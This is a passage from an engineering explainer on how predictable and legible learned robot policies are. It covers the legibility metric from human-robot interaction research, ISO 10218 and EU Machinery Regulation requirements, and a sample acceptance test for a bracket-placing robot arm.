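Research on human-robot interaction splits the idea further. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa call a motion predictable if it matches what an observer expects when the observer already knows the goal. They call it legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly from the start of the motion. To score legibility, they average the observer's confidence in the true goal over the course of the motion:

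$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G \mid \xi_{0\to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}.$$

$P(G \mid \xi_{0\to t})$ is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal $G$ after watching the motion $\xi$ up to time $t$. The weight $f(t)$, for example $T-t$, is larger early in the motion because a correct guess is more useful while there is still time to react.

Suppose an arm is reaching for the right-hand cup of two. With a straight reach, an observer's confidence that it is heading for that cup might be 50%, 55%, 70% and 95% at four moments. With a reach that first swings out to the right, it might be 60%, 85%, 95% and 99%. If the four moments have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the straight reach scores 0.60 and the curved one 0.78. The straight reach is still more predictable, because most people would expect it from an arm they knew was heading for that cup, so a robot can't always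 have both properties.

Dragan and colleagues tested this with videos of reaching motions. Viewers who had to guess the goal did better with the exaggerated motions, while viewers who already knew the goal found the direct ones closer to what they expected. In a later experiment, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), people worked with a real robot most fluently when its motion was legible. Motion planned to reach the goal and avoid collisions, without considering the person watching, made coordination worse.

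These experiments used planned reaches towards a few known objects, so they don't show how well people anticipate a learned policy. An evaluator could easily test this by showing people the first half of some recorded episodes and asking where the arm is going. A worker can get used to a consistent detour in a few days, so low spread in the path helps regular colleagues more than it helps visitors.

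### What the safety rules require

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. In its two-part 2025 edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot itself, and *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* covers the workplace around it, including a risk assessment for contact between moving parts and operators.

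Part 1 has sections on monitoring the robot's speed, restricting where it can move, stopping it, and limiting its stopping time and distance. It also covers three ways to let a robot work close to people. In hand-guided control, an operator leads the robot by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as somebody approaches. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people but can't press hard enough to injure them. None of its section headings concerns how much a learned policy varies, but the limits apply to the robot's motion whatever program produces it.

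The standard is written for workplaces closed to the public, where the operators are working adults. It excludes service robots and consumer products, so a kitchen robot in a private home needs other rules.

ISO 10218 does deal with probability, but for safety functions such as the protective stop. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, which sells machine safety software, the lower class is for very weak robots, whose safety functions usually have to meet "performance level b". ISO 13849-1 defines this level as fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Most industrial robots fall in the higher class and face stricter requirements.

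The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. The German testing company TÜV NORD notes in *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the old rules and the new ones.

The regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury. This is close to the limit on bad outcomes above, and variance plays no part in it. Several of its requirements still bear on predictability:

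- Errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct it.
- Where relevant, such a machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.
- Manufacturers must prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, and must also address the psychological stress of working with the machine.

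The requirement to communicate planned actions is the closest the law comes to requiring legibility. A manufacturer could presumably meet it with a screen, a light or the robot's motion.

The regulation requires an independent body to assess any machine-learning system that has self-evolving behaviour and performs a safety function, but it doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The law's introduction excludes software that can't learn or evolve and only executes certain automated functions. A policy with frozen parameters that sorts brackets, while a conventional controller handles the stops, seems exempt from this assessment because it neither learns nor performs a safety function. But the testing company Intertek, in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, thinks the term may also cover trained models whose behaviour adapts during operation. Many robot policies could fit that description.

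Official guidance may settle the question, but it isn't ready and won't be legally binding. The European Commission's editorial group reported in October 2026 that its drafts on AI-based safety functions still lacked full approval, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The chapters released so far cover other subjects, such as cybersecurity and vibration.

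In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved most of the rules for AI in machinery from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to the Machinery Regulation. In principle, this spares manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by the French organisation EUROGIP. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements, which the EU describes as addressing risks such as unpredictable model behaviour and poor robustness. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life.

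European law will probably require consistency from some robot policies by 2028. However, Article 15, ISO 10218's listed requirements and the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements set no numerical limit on a policy's variance.

### Letting separate safety systems carry the burden

Rules that concentrate on speed, force and stopping make sense because a learned policy is too complicated to check line by line. Engineers instead put a simpler controller between the policy and the motors. It slows or stops the arm if its speed, position or contact force goes over a limit. If this controller works, it enforces those limits however erratic the policy is.

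Testing can't provide as much assurance about a policy as engineers can have about a stop circuit. To show at 95% confidence that a policy causes fewer than one dangerous event per 100,000 hours, an evaluator would need to run it for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years nonstop, without one. Engineers can achieve that level for a stop circuit because it has few parts and their failure rates are known.

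Stopping a robot isn't always harmless. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, and an arm that halts suddenly may drop what it is holding. If a robot takes half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in that time, so the robot has to react well before anyone is within reach. Limits on speed and force also don't prevent every kind of harm, since an arm can stay within them and still pour boiling water on somebody.

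Frequent stops also make the robot less useful. Suppose it makes 60 attempts an hour and 5% of them end in a protective stop. If a worker needs three minutes to check and restart it each time, the robot is idle for nine minutes of every hour. Workers who have to do this all day will be tempted to bypass the sensor that causes the stops. A robot that keeps nudging its operator may also be miserable to work with, even if the force stays below the limit and nobody is injured.

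The European Union lets manufacturers use emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards. Manufacturers must first remove hazards through the machine's design, then add protective measures for the risks that remain, and finally warn users about any risks still left. It makes sense to use the separate controller to limit how badly an episode can go, and to test the policy to find out how often the controller has to step in.

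### An acceptance test for one robot

Suppose a robot arm places metal brackets in one of two trays beside a worker. Its policy was trained offline, and its parameters are frozen. A separate safety controller limits its speed and stops it if the contact force gets too high. The robot will make 200 placements per shift over 220 shifts, or 44,000 a year, and the owner has to decide whether to install it.

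The owner counts a placement as a failure if the arm drops the bracket, misses the tray, triggers a protective stop or takes longer than 20 seconds. Two failures per shift, a rate of 1%, would be tolerable because the worker can deal with each in about a minute.

If a policy completes 299 placements without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence (see the section on sample sizes). But a test that allows no failures rejects many good policies. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 attempts. The owner therefore plans 480 placements and allows one failure. This also keeps the upper bound just under 1%, and the same policy now has a 92% chance of passing. A policy with a true rate of 0.5% is also acceptable, but would pass only 31% of the time. A larger test that allowed more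 failures could keep the same bound and pass that policy more often.

The 480 placements are spread over six days, 80 a day, at different times and with bracket positions drawn at random. Before the first placement, the owner writes down the following limits.

| What the owner measures | Limit |
|---|---|
| Failures | At most 1 in 480 placements |
| Worst-episode deviation in each block of ten, leaving out any failure | No lower than −20% |
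| Peak force on a dummy hand with a force sensor | At most 100 newtons |
| Anticipation | New workers name the right tray from the first half of the motion in at least 54 of 60 recordings |

The limit on worst-episode deviation detects placements that succeed but nearly go wrong. If nine placements in a block return 95 and a clumsy tenth returns 70, the mean is 92.5 and the deviation is −24%, so the policy fails the test. The limit isn't very strict. If returns were normally distributed with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 5, the policy would exceed it in fewer than 2% of such tests. Each block has to contain ten placements because the worst of 480 would lie much further below the mean.

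The force limit needs separate trials, because the arm shouldn't touch the dummy hand at all in an ordinary placement. In these trials, the owner puts the hand directly in the arm's path, at the points where the arm moves fastest and where it could trap fingers against a tray. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO has mostly merged into ISO 10218, allowed up to 140 newtons on a trapped hand, so a limit of 100 newtons leaves some margin.

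Even if none of the 480 placements exceeds 100 newtons, the test only shows that the rate of hard contacts is below 0.62%. At 44,000 placements a year, that would allow up to about 270 hard contacts. The test is good enough for assessing the risk of dropped brackets but nowhere near good enough for assessing the risk of injuries, so the arm needs the separate controller, and the owner has to test that controller too.

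If the policy meets all four limits, the owner installs it. The result applies to this policy, on this arm, at this bench. The owner repeats the test after any of these events:

- Somebody retrains the policy or switches to another checkpoint, even one from the same training run.
- Somebody changes the gripper, camera, control software or safety settings.
- The brackets, trays, lighting or position of the worker change beyond what the test covered.
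- The arm presses on anybody with more than 100 newtons.
- Seven or more placements fail in one shift.

If the true failure rate were 1%, chance alone would produce seven failures in a shift about once a year, so the last trigger should cause few false alarms. The owner should also add up the failures each month, because a rate that rises slowly from 0.2% to 1.5% would rarely produce seven failures in one shift.

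Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan can count as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and so requires new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change has to carry out a new conformity assessment. A policy that kept learning at the bench would be even harder to approve, because every update would produce an untested policy.
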